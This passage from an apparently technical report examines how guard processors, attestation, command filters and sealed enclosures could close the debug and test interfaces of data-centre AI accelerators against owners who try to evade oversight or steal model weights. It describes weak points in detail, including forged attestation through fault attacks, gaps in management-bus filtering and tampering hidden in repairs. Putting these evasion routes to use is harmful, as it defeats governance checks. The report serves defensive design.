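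The purpose of the 1,042 remaining fields is undocumented, and Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain them. Together they hold about 4 kB, enough for 130 keys of 32 bytes, though nothing suggests that they contain keys. A setting that the host can change could matter more to a guard processor than many that it can only read. The scan only read the fields, so it doesn't show whether the host can change any of them.

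The experiment tests the firewall between the PCIe link and the registers. JTAG and the management bus enter the chip through other circuits, which may reach the same registers without crossing that firewall. The scan could have given the same results whether the JTAG port was open or locked. Researchers would have to test JTAG with a debug probe and the management bus with commands from the BMC, comparing the access each gets in the two modes.

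### Limits of a report about oneself

A signature shows which key signed a report but doesn't prove that the contents are true. On the H100, altered firmware should produce a different attestation key, because the GPU derives the key from firmware measurements. But this depends on the code that takes the measurements. An attacker who caused a fault during measurement, or took control of the security processor after it had derived the key, might obtain a false report with a valid signature. Nobody has publicly shown this on an H100, but the fault attacks on smaller chips make it a reasonable concern.

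A report can also be wrong without an attack. Firmware might read the JTAG switch correctly while a separate test circuit has its own switch that no field in the report covers. A standard field carries only the information the maker has connected to it. If the maker has hidden a test mode, the report will look the same whether that mode is on or off. The maker also controls the root certificate and the reference values, so attestation offers little protection against a dishonest maker.

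An owner with many accelerators could try to have an untouched GPU answer the challenge with a genuine report while the guard processor's data goes to another GPU with an open debug port. To prevent this, the guard can encrypt each session key so that only the chip that signed the report can recover it. The GPU with the open port could not then decrypt the data.

### Repeated checks

The accelerator's state can change just after a successful check. Changing the H100's mode requires a reset, which the guard processor would detect, but a debug unlock may not need a reset at that moment. Caliptra, for instance, can complete an unlock long after start-up.

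Even frequent checks can miss a brief debug session if the report covers only the present. If a debug port opens for one second at a random time and the guard processor checks once an hour, the chance of catching it open is 1 in 3,600. SPDM solves this by recording whether debugging has occurred since the last reset, so any later check before the next reset would reveal the session. If the owner resets the accelerator first, the broken connection alerts the guard, and the permanent debug bit would show that debugging had occurred.

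The checks should use little bandwidth. With 48-byte hashes in SPDM's format, 64 records take up about 3.5 kB, which even a 400 kHz management bus could carry in 0.08 seconds. DMTF also defines a field that shows whether any measurement changed while the verifier was collecting them, although a device may report that it does not detect such changes.

The interval between checks limits how much data an attacker can copy before the guard processor reacts. At 50 MHz, JTAG could move up to 22.5 GB in an hour, more than a quarter of an H100's memory, but only 375 MB in a minute. Checking every minute would therefore make it much harder to steal a large model through one port, but it would not protect a session key, which is far smaller.

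### Withholding and erasing keys

A cautious guard processor would release a session key only if the accelerator's report was fresh, the firmware was on its approved list, and debugging had been off since the last reset. The key would expire after a short time unless a new report passed the same checks. Without a valid key, the accelerator could not exchange data over the encrypted links, so it could at most work alone.

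Erasing keys when debug access opens gives faster protection and doesn't depend on a truthful report. An accelerator could clear the session keys in its link-encryption engines whenever a debug port or test mode opens, just as Caliptra erases its own secrets. The guard processor would then lose its encrypted connection and could refuse to restore it. The erasure has to finish before the port becomes usable, or a debugger might read the keys first.

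Clearing the HBM takes longer. Overwriting 80 GB at 3 TB/s would take about 27 milliseconds, so the hardware should keep the port closed for at least that long. Intel requires devices to erase confidential data when the host stops an interface or resets the device. An owner who controls the host could delay the stop command, so the accelerator should start the erasure itself.

Caliptra, DICE and the PCIe rules already include parts of these measures, but no source covered here describes an accelerator that combines them for a guard processor. The measures would also fail against a test mode that the maker had not connected to the erasure circuit.

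### Testing samples independently

Independent tests can find debug or test access that no field in an attestation report shows. An auditor could attach equipment to the ports of selected accelerators and compare the responses with the maker's description. With the maker's help, the auditor could also enable debugging on one H100 and compare its attestation reports from before and after. If any of the 64 records in the report changed, guard processors could check those records. If none changed, the report would not cover that kind of debugging.

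Testing one module may be enough to find a flaw in the design, because every copy has it, but finding individual modules that an owner has altered takes a larger sample. If the owner has altered a fraction *p* of a large fleet, a random sample of *n* modules has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* of including at least one altered module. With 1% altered, a sample of 300 modules has a 95% chance. If the owner has altered only one module in 10,000 to steal a model, the same sample has a 3% chance. Sampling is therefore much better suited to detecting large-scale evasion than a single theft.

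A port that doesn't respond may still have a hidden test mode. If only a 256-bit code unlocks that mode, an auditor can't find the mode by guessing the code. The auditor would need the maker's design files and evidence that the finished chip matches them.

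## Sealing, rerouting or removing the interfaces

An attestation report about debug access is only as reliable as the chip that produces it. To avoid relying on these reports, designers can remove, reroute or seal the interfaces. The chip's maker can permanently disable an interface inside the chip, or the board's designer can leave its pins unconnected. The guard processor can take over the connection and filter the commands. A secure enclosure can surround the interface, so that an owner who reaches it leaves evidence or loses the hardware.

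### The remedies interface by interface

| Interface | Disable in the chip | Leave pins unconnected | Route through the guard | Enclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTAG and UART | Strong, if the fuse check holds | Ends use from the board; contacts remain | Poor fit; the same operations read a sensor or rewrite memory | Covers the remaining contacts |
| Scan and test modes | Needed, because several ports may lead to them | Not enough if test data can use PCIe | Can block test traffic on PCIe, given the maker's address list | Protects wires between guard and chip |
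| HBM direct access port | Lock bit, set at every start | Good fit, with the enabling pin tied low | Little use in service | Needed if contacts reach the outside of the package |
| Fuse programming | Lock the fuses after manufacture | Rarely enough; firmware may program fuses | Guard could approve each change | Hinders fault attacks, not commands |
| Management bus | Impractical in service | Ends monitoring and power control | Best fit | Protects wires behind the filter |
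| Firmware flash and recovery | Prevents security fixes | Possible if the guard supplies firmware at start-up | Guard checks or supplies each image | Protects the flash chip |

No manufacturer has publicly described a data-centre accelerator that closes all of these interfaces, so the table is a judgement based on how each interface works. It is hard for an outsider to check whether an interface has been disabled inside the chip. An auditor can see that nothing on the circuit board connects to a contact, but the circuit behind the contact may still work.

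An input pin left unconnected can pick up electrical noise, so the designer has to tie it to a safe level, which is high for JTAG's TMS pin and low for the pin that enables HBM's direct access port. The OAM standard requires JTAG on the connector, so a module that leaves JTAG off would not comply.

The accelerator can't run without its power pins, so only an enclosure can protect them. Putting the voltage regulators inside the enclosure too would make it harder for an owner to cause a precise voltage fault.

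### Filtering a management bus

A guard on the management bus may need to allow temperature readings but block changes to settings. On a simple sensor, reads and writes begin with the same 18 clock cycles, which carry the sensor's address and a register number. The guard can forward those cycles, then let the exchange continue if the BMC starts a read or cut it off if the BMC sends a data byte.

It also needs a list of permitted registers, because on some chips a single byte is a complete command. Open Se Cura's *Using I2C host for SMBus commands* describes an even shorter "quick command", which sends its one bit of data in place of the read/write flag, so a rule that allows every read could let a command through.

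Lattice Semiconductor's *Lattice Sentry I2C Filter IP Core* describes a ready-made filter that relays traffic between one controller and several chips. It checks commands against a list of permitted commands and allows all reads, so it could protect settings but would not stop an owner from reading a log or a memory dump. The server's main processor can set the list, but on a governed accelerator only the guard should be able to set it. *I3C Filter IP Core* describes a similar product for I3C.

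The guard can't filter MCTP by separating reads from writes, because MCTP over SMBus sends every packet as a write, including temperature requests and their replies. The guard has to parse the message inside instead. The table shows what it would check in a request to an NVIDIA GPU. The NVIDIA fields come from OpenBMC's code, and the others from DMTF's formats.

| Field | Value in a permitted request | Reason to check it |
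|---|---|---|
| SMBus address | The GPU's address | Other chips share the bus |
| SMBus command code | 0F in hexadecimal, for MCTP | Excludes direct register writes |
| MCTP destination | The GPU's endpoint number | A component may forward packets to others |
| Packet flags | Both start and end of message | Excludes messages split across packets |
| Message format and vendor | Vendor-defined, NVIDIA | Excludes PLDM firmware updates |
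| Request flag | Request | Excludes forged replies |
| NVIDIA message type | 3, platform environment | Excludes most other command families |
| Command | 0, read temperature | Type 3 includes other commands |
| Data size and sensor number | One sensor on the guard's list | Excludes extra or malformed data |

A guard that checked only the message type would let too much through. In code that Google publishes, a command to check an SPI transfer has the same message type as a temperature reading, and SPI is the usual connection to a flash chip. The SPI command also contains a code for the operation, so a guard that permitted only some SPI operations would have to parse that field too. The owner isn't limited to ordinary management software, because Google's command-line tool can send raw requests. The guard should refuse everything not on its list, including commands that the maker adds later.

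If the BMC and the accelerator set up an encrypted SPDM session, the guard can't read these fields unless it holds the session key. A simpler design would have the guard send its own fixed requests to the accelerator, store the readings and answer the BMC from the stored copy. The owner's messages would never reach the accelerator, so the guard wouldn't need to filter them, and an attacker couldn't exploit differences in how the guard and the accelerator interpret them.

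Server boards already have filters, and these need maintenance. Intel has changed the list of flash commands permitted by a chip that protects server firmware, according to the chip's release notes. A guard could protect an accelerator's firmware storage in the same way. In May 2023, Intel also noted an issue with the SMBus filter on an OAM version of a server when used with a particular BMC release. A similar fault in a guard could cut off monitoring for a whole fleet, so whoever controls the list of permitted commands must be able to correct it quickly.

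### Where the enclosure ends

A filter doesn't help if the owner can attach a probe behind it, so the enclosure has to contain the guard, the accelerator and the wires between them. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries of several sizes.

| Boundary | What it protects | What the owner can still touch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip package | The die, HBM and the wiring between them | All package contacts, board flash and voltage regulators |
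| Module | Package contacts, board flash and regulators | Connector pins, including JTAG, SMBus and test pins |
| Tray | Module connectors, the baseboard and usually the BMC | NVLink and network cables, the management network and power |
| Rack | Links between trays | External network, management network, power and coolant |

The owner still controls the management network under the larger boundaries. A sealed rack keeps a technician's probe away from the JTAG pins, but a BMC inside the rack might still operate those pins on commands sent from outside. The designer would have to disconnect the BMC from the debug ports or filter its network traffic.

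Larger enclosures are faster to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But they are more likely to contain something that needs repair. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, 34% of eight-accelerator trays and 98% of 72-accelerator racks would have at least one failure a year. An attacker who opens a larger enclosure also gains access to many accelerators.

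Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can open after sealing, and suggest including spare accelerators. At the same 5% failure rate, a sealed rack would need to start with about 88 accelerators, or 22% more, to have 72 working after four years. Petrie and Aarne guess roughly that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. Spares suit NVIDIA's NVL72, where accelerators connect through a central hub, better than the grids that link Google's TPUs, where one failed chip complicates routing.

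### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and continuous video, both of which inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected would probably be difficult. Evidence of tampering deters an owner who wants to cheat secretly, but not a state that has decided to break an agreement openly.

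A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as someone breaks in. For example, sensors can measure the resistance or capacitance of a fine conductor embedded in the wall, which changes if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner disconnects the power.

The enclosure can also derive a secret key from the physical properties of its own wall. Damage to the wall changes the key, even without a battery. However, generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could unlock every device by leaking that firmware.

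Erasing keys and memory protects a model's weights, but the accelerator can still do calculations for its owner. To prevent that, the tamper response has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and designing it to work only with a particular pattern of programmed and unprogrammed ones. When the sensors detect a break-in, a circuit programs many more antifuses, and the pattern no longer matches. The maker has to design this into the chip, whereas capacitors that send a destructive voltage into the accelerator are simpler and could work with existing designs.

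If false alarms disabled 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000 accelerators each year, the operator would lose 100 of them, worth millions of dollars. Cooling is also difficult because a single NVIDIA B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat, which has to cross the wall. Petrie and Aarne propose passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that exchanges heat at the wall.

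Only four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken these products, although an older IBM device did not withstand attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost the attacker. That cost matters because a state that wanted 10,000 accelerators for a secret training run might have to open thousands of enclosures without triggering them.

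### Graphcore's IPU Trusted Extensions

One AI accelerator design is public in enough detail to show how its makers handled these interfaces. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which Microsoft and Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 accelerator as an experiment. ITX encrypts the code and data that cross the PCIe link. It added less than 1% to the chip and slowed training by less than 5%.

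ITX has a trusted mode in which the host can't reach the accelerator's memory or configuration registers. Only two controllers on the board keep access. One is the root of trust, which manages keys and attestation, and the other starts the accelerator and monitors its power supply. The mode ends only with a reset, which erases the keys and memory.

Vaswani and colleagues list JTAG access as prohibited, but the board depends on JTAG because the second controller uses it to communicate with the accelerator. The root of trust has no direct connection to the accelerator and has to go through this controller, so session keys presumably cross the JTAG wires. They acknowledge that someone with physical access to the board could retrieve these keys or falsify the measurement of the controller's firmware. Cutting the JTAG wires would disable the accelerator, so they propose moving the root of trust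 onto the accelerator's die. They also left the links between accelerators unencrypted and recommend encrypting them in later versions.

The protection against a dishonest factory is stronger. The root of trust generates its own secret when it first starts, so neither the factory nor Graphcore ever holds a copy. In the planned production process, its firmware would arrive encrypted, and a separate security device would release the key only to a genuine chip. Graphcore would also put a secret in the start-up code of each batch. After assembly, it could send the board a random number and check the signed reply to detect whether someone had substituted a chip running malicious firmware.

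ITX's published table of threats covers JTAG, the PCIe link, the board's wires and factory provisioning. It has no entry for scan chains, manufacturing test modes or boards returned for repair. ITX does not cover HBM's test ports, because the GC200 keeps its working data in about 900 MB of memory on the die. Like NVIDIA's confidential mode, ITX protects a tenant, and the host can end the trusted mode and use the accelerator normally. A guard processor would still have to withhold data or keys from an owner who ended the trusted mode.

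### The cost of closing access

Makers have good reasons to keep debug and test access. When an accelerator fails, JTAG and scan chains help engineers find the faulty circuit. Without them, engineers might have to cut the chip open, and a defect that affects thousands of accelerators could take longer to find. Operators need temperature readings to prevent overheating and field tests to find chips that corrupt results. They also need a way to recover from a failed firmware update, because a sealed module that can't recover is a total loss.

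A verifier can object that keeping each access route closed depends on a fuse, a filter or the holder of a signing key, and that an owner needs only one of them to fail. A regulator who doesn't trust the maker also can't be sure that the maker will refuse an unlock request. The table lists possible compromises, inferred from the designs of individual interfaces.

| Function | Possible compromise | Remaining cost |
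|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis | An unlock that permanently destroys the chip's keys and its ability to join a cluster | The chip can't return to service, and erasure may remove evidence of the fault |
| Repair returns | Replace whole modules and have a witness present when anyone opens one | More spares and more scrap |
| Field testing | A built-in test that reports only pass or fail | Misses some faults that patterns from outside would find |
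| Firmware recovery | The guard stores approved images and sends them itself | A failed guard can leave the accelerator unusable |
| Fleet monitoring | Filtered readings and power limits | Fewer remote diagnostics |

Monitoring is the easiest to accommodate, because ordinary readings reveal little and operators rarely need to change protected settings. Failure analysis is harder, because access that helps an engineer find a fault would also help an attacker.

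Repairs can also hide tampering. At a 5% annual failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need about 5,000 repairs a year, and a secretive owner could disguise an attack as one of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest formal maintenance procedures to prevent this. Replacing whole modules would simplify the procedure, because nobody would need to open an enclosure at the data centre.

### Testing the black-box claim

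Closing pins from outside supports Petrie and Aarne's claim that a guard can treat the accelerator as a black box. If every wire that crosses the enclosure either passes through the guard or carries only power, a hidden test port inside has no path out that bypasses the guard, so the guard's designer doesn't need to know the port exists.

The claim fails where the owner can reach a contact and only a fuse keeps the port closed. Protection then depends on the circuit that reads the fuse, the firmware that uses the result, and the absence of another route to the same function. Each of these is hard for outsiders to check. Gu and colleagues find that keeping NVIDIA's confidential computing compatible with existing software makes the system more complex and its guarantees harder to analyse.

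Even a perfect enclosure must let the data links through, and some chips accept test commands over one of those links, PCIe. A guard can block these commands only if it can recognise them, which requires information from the chip's maker.

Two research prototypes enforce security from outside unmodified accelerators. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, HETEE, a design for a tamper-resistant box that holds a security controller, PCIe switches and ordinary accelerators. The controller is meant to be the only trusted part, but Zhu and colleagues also assume that malicious code can't stop the accelerator's firmware from carrying out a reset, and that a full restart clears everything. On an NVIDIA TITAN X, a software reset took about one second and cleared the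 main memories, but its effect on other storage was unknown. Cutting the power cleared everything but took minutes.

The second is a PCIe guard, which *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested with five accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame, without changing the accelerators or their drivers. Language models took between 0.05% and 5.67% longer to respond. The design seals the guard and the accelerator in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors, whose readings a remote user can check. It assumes that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code and is protected from tampering, so it depends on the manufacturer being honest.

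The prototypes are good evidence that a guard can work without knowing much about an accelerator's internals, but not that it can work without trusting them. For some purposes, the guard can replace trust with a physical measure. If it controls the power supply, it can clear ordinary memory by cutting the power for long enough, whatever the firmware does. Petrie and Aarne use a power cycle in this way before they start counting the calculations in a training run. However, a power cycle would not clear flash or fuses, and the count may come from performance counters inside the accelerator, which the guard would have to trust. Estimating the count from power use avoids relying on those counters but is less direct.

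### Built-in and retrofitted guards

A guard on the accelerator's die is harder to remove, and an attacker can't easily probe the signals between the guard and the accelerator. But the two may share fuses, power and scan chains, and auditors then need the design of every shared part. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that deep integration makes outside audits harder, and suggest putting the guard in a separate block whose design the maker can publish.

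A retrofitted guard has its own chip and keys, but the space between it and the accelerator is its weak point. Wang and colleagues' *SoK* survey of 51 designs finds that a guard on the data path can filter commands and prevent leaks on the bus, but that defending the accelerator's memory against physical tampering requires protection in the accelerator itself. A retrofitted guard therefore also needs an enclosure around the accelerator.

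Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the maker starts work. A tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators might be ready in one to three years. For accelerators already in use, closing off the pins from outside is more realistic and requires less trust in the maker, though it would still require trusting firmware that the maker has already signed.
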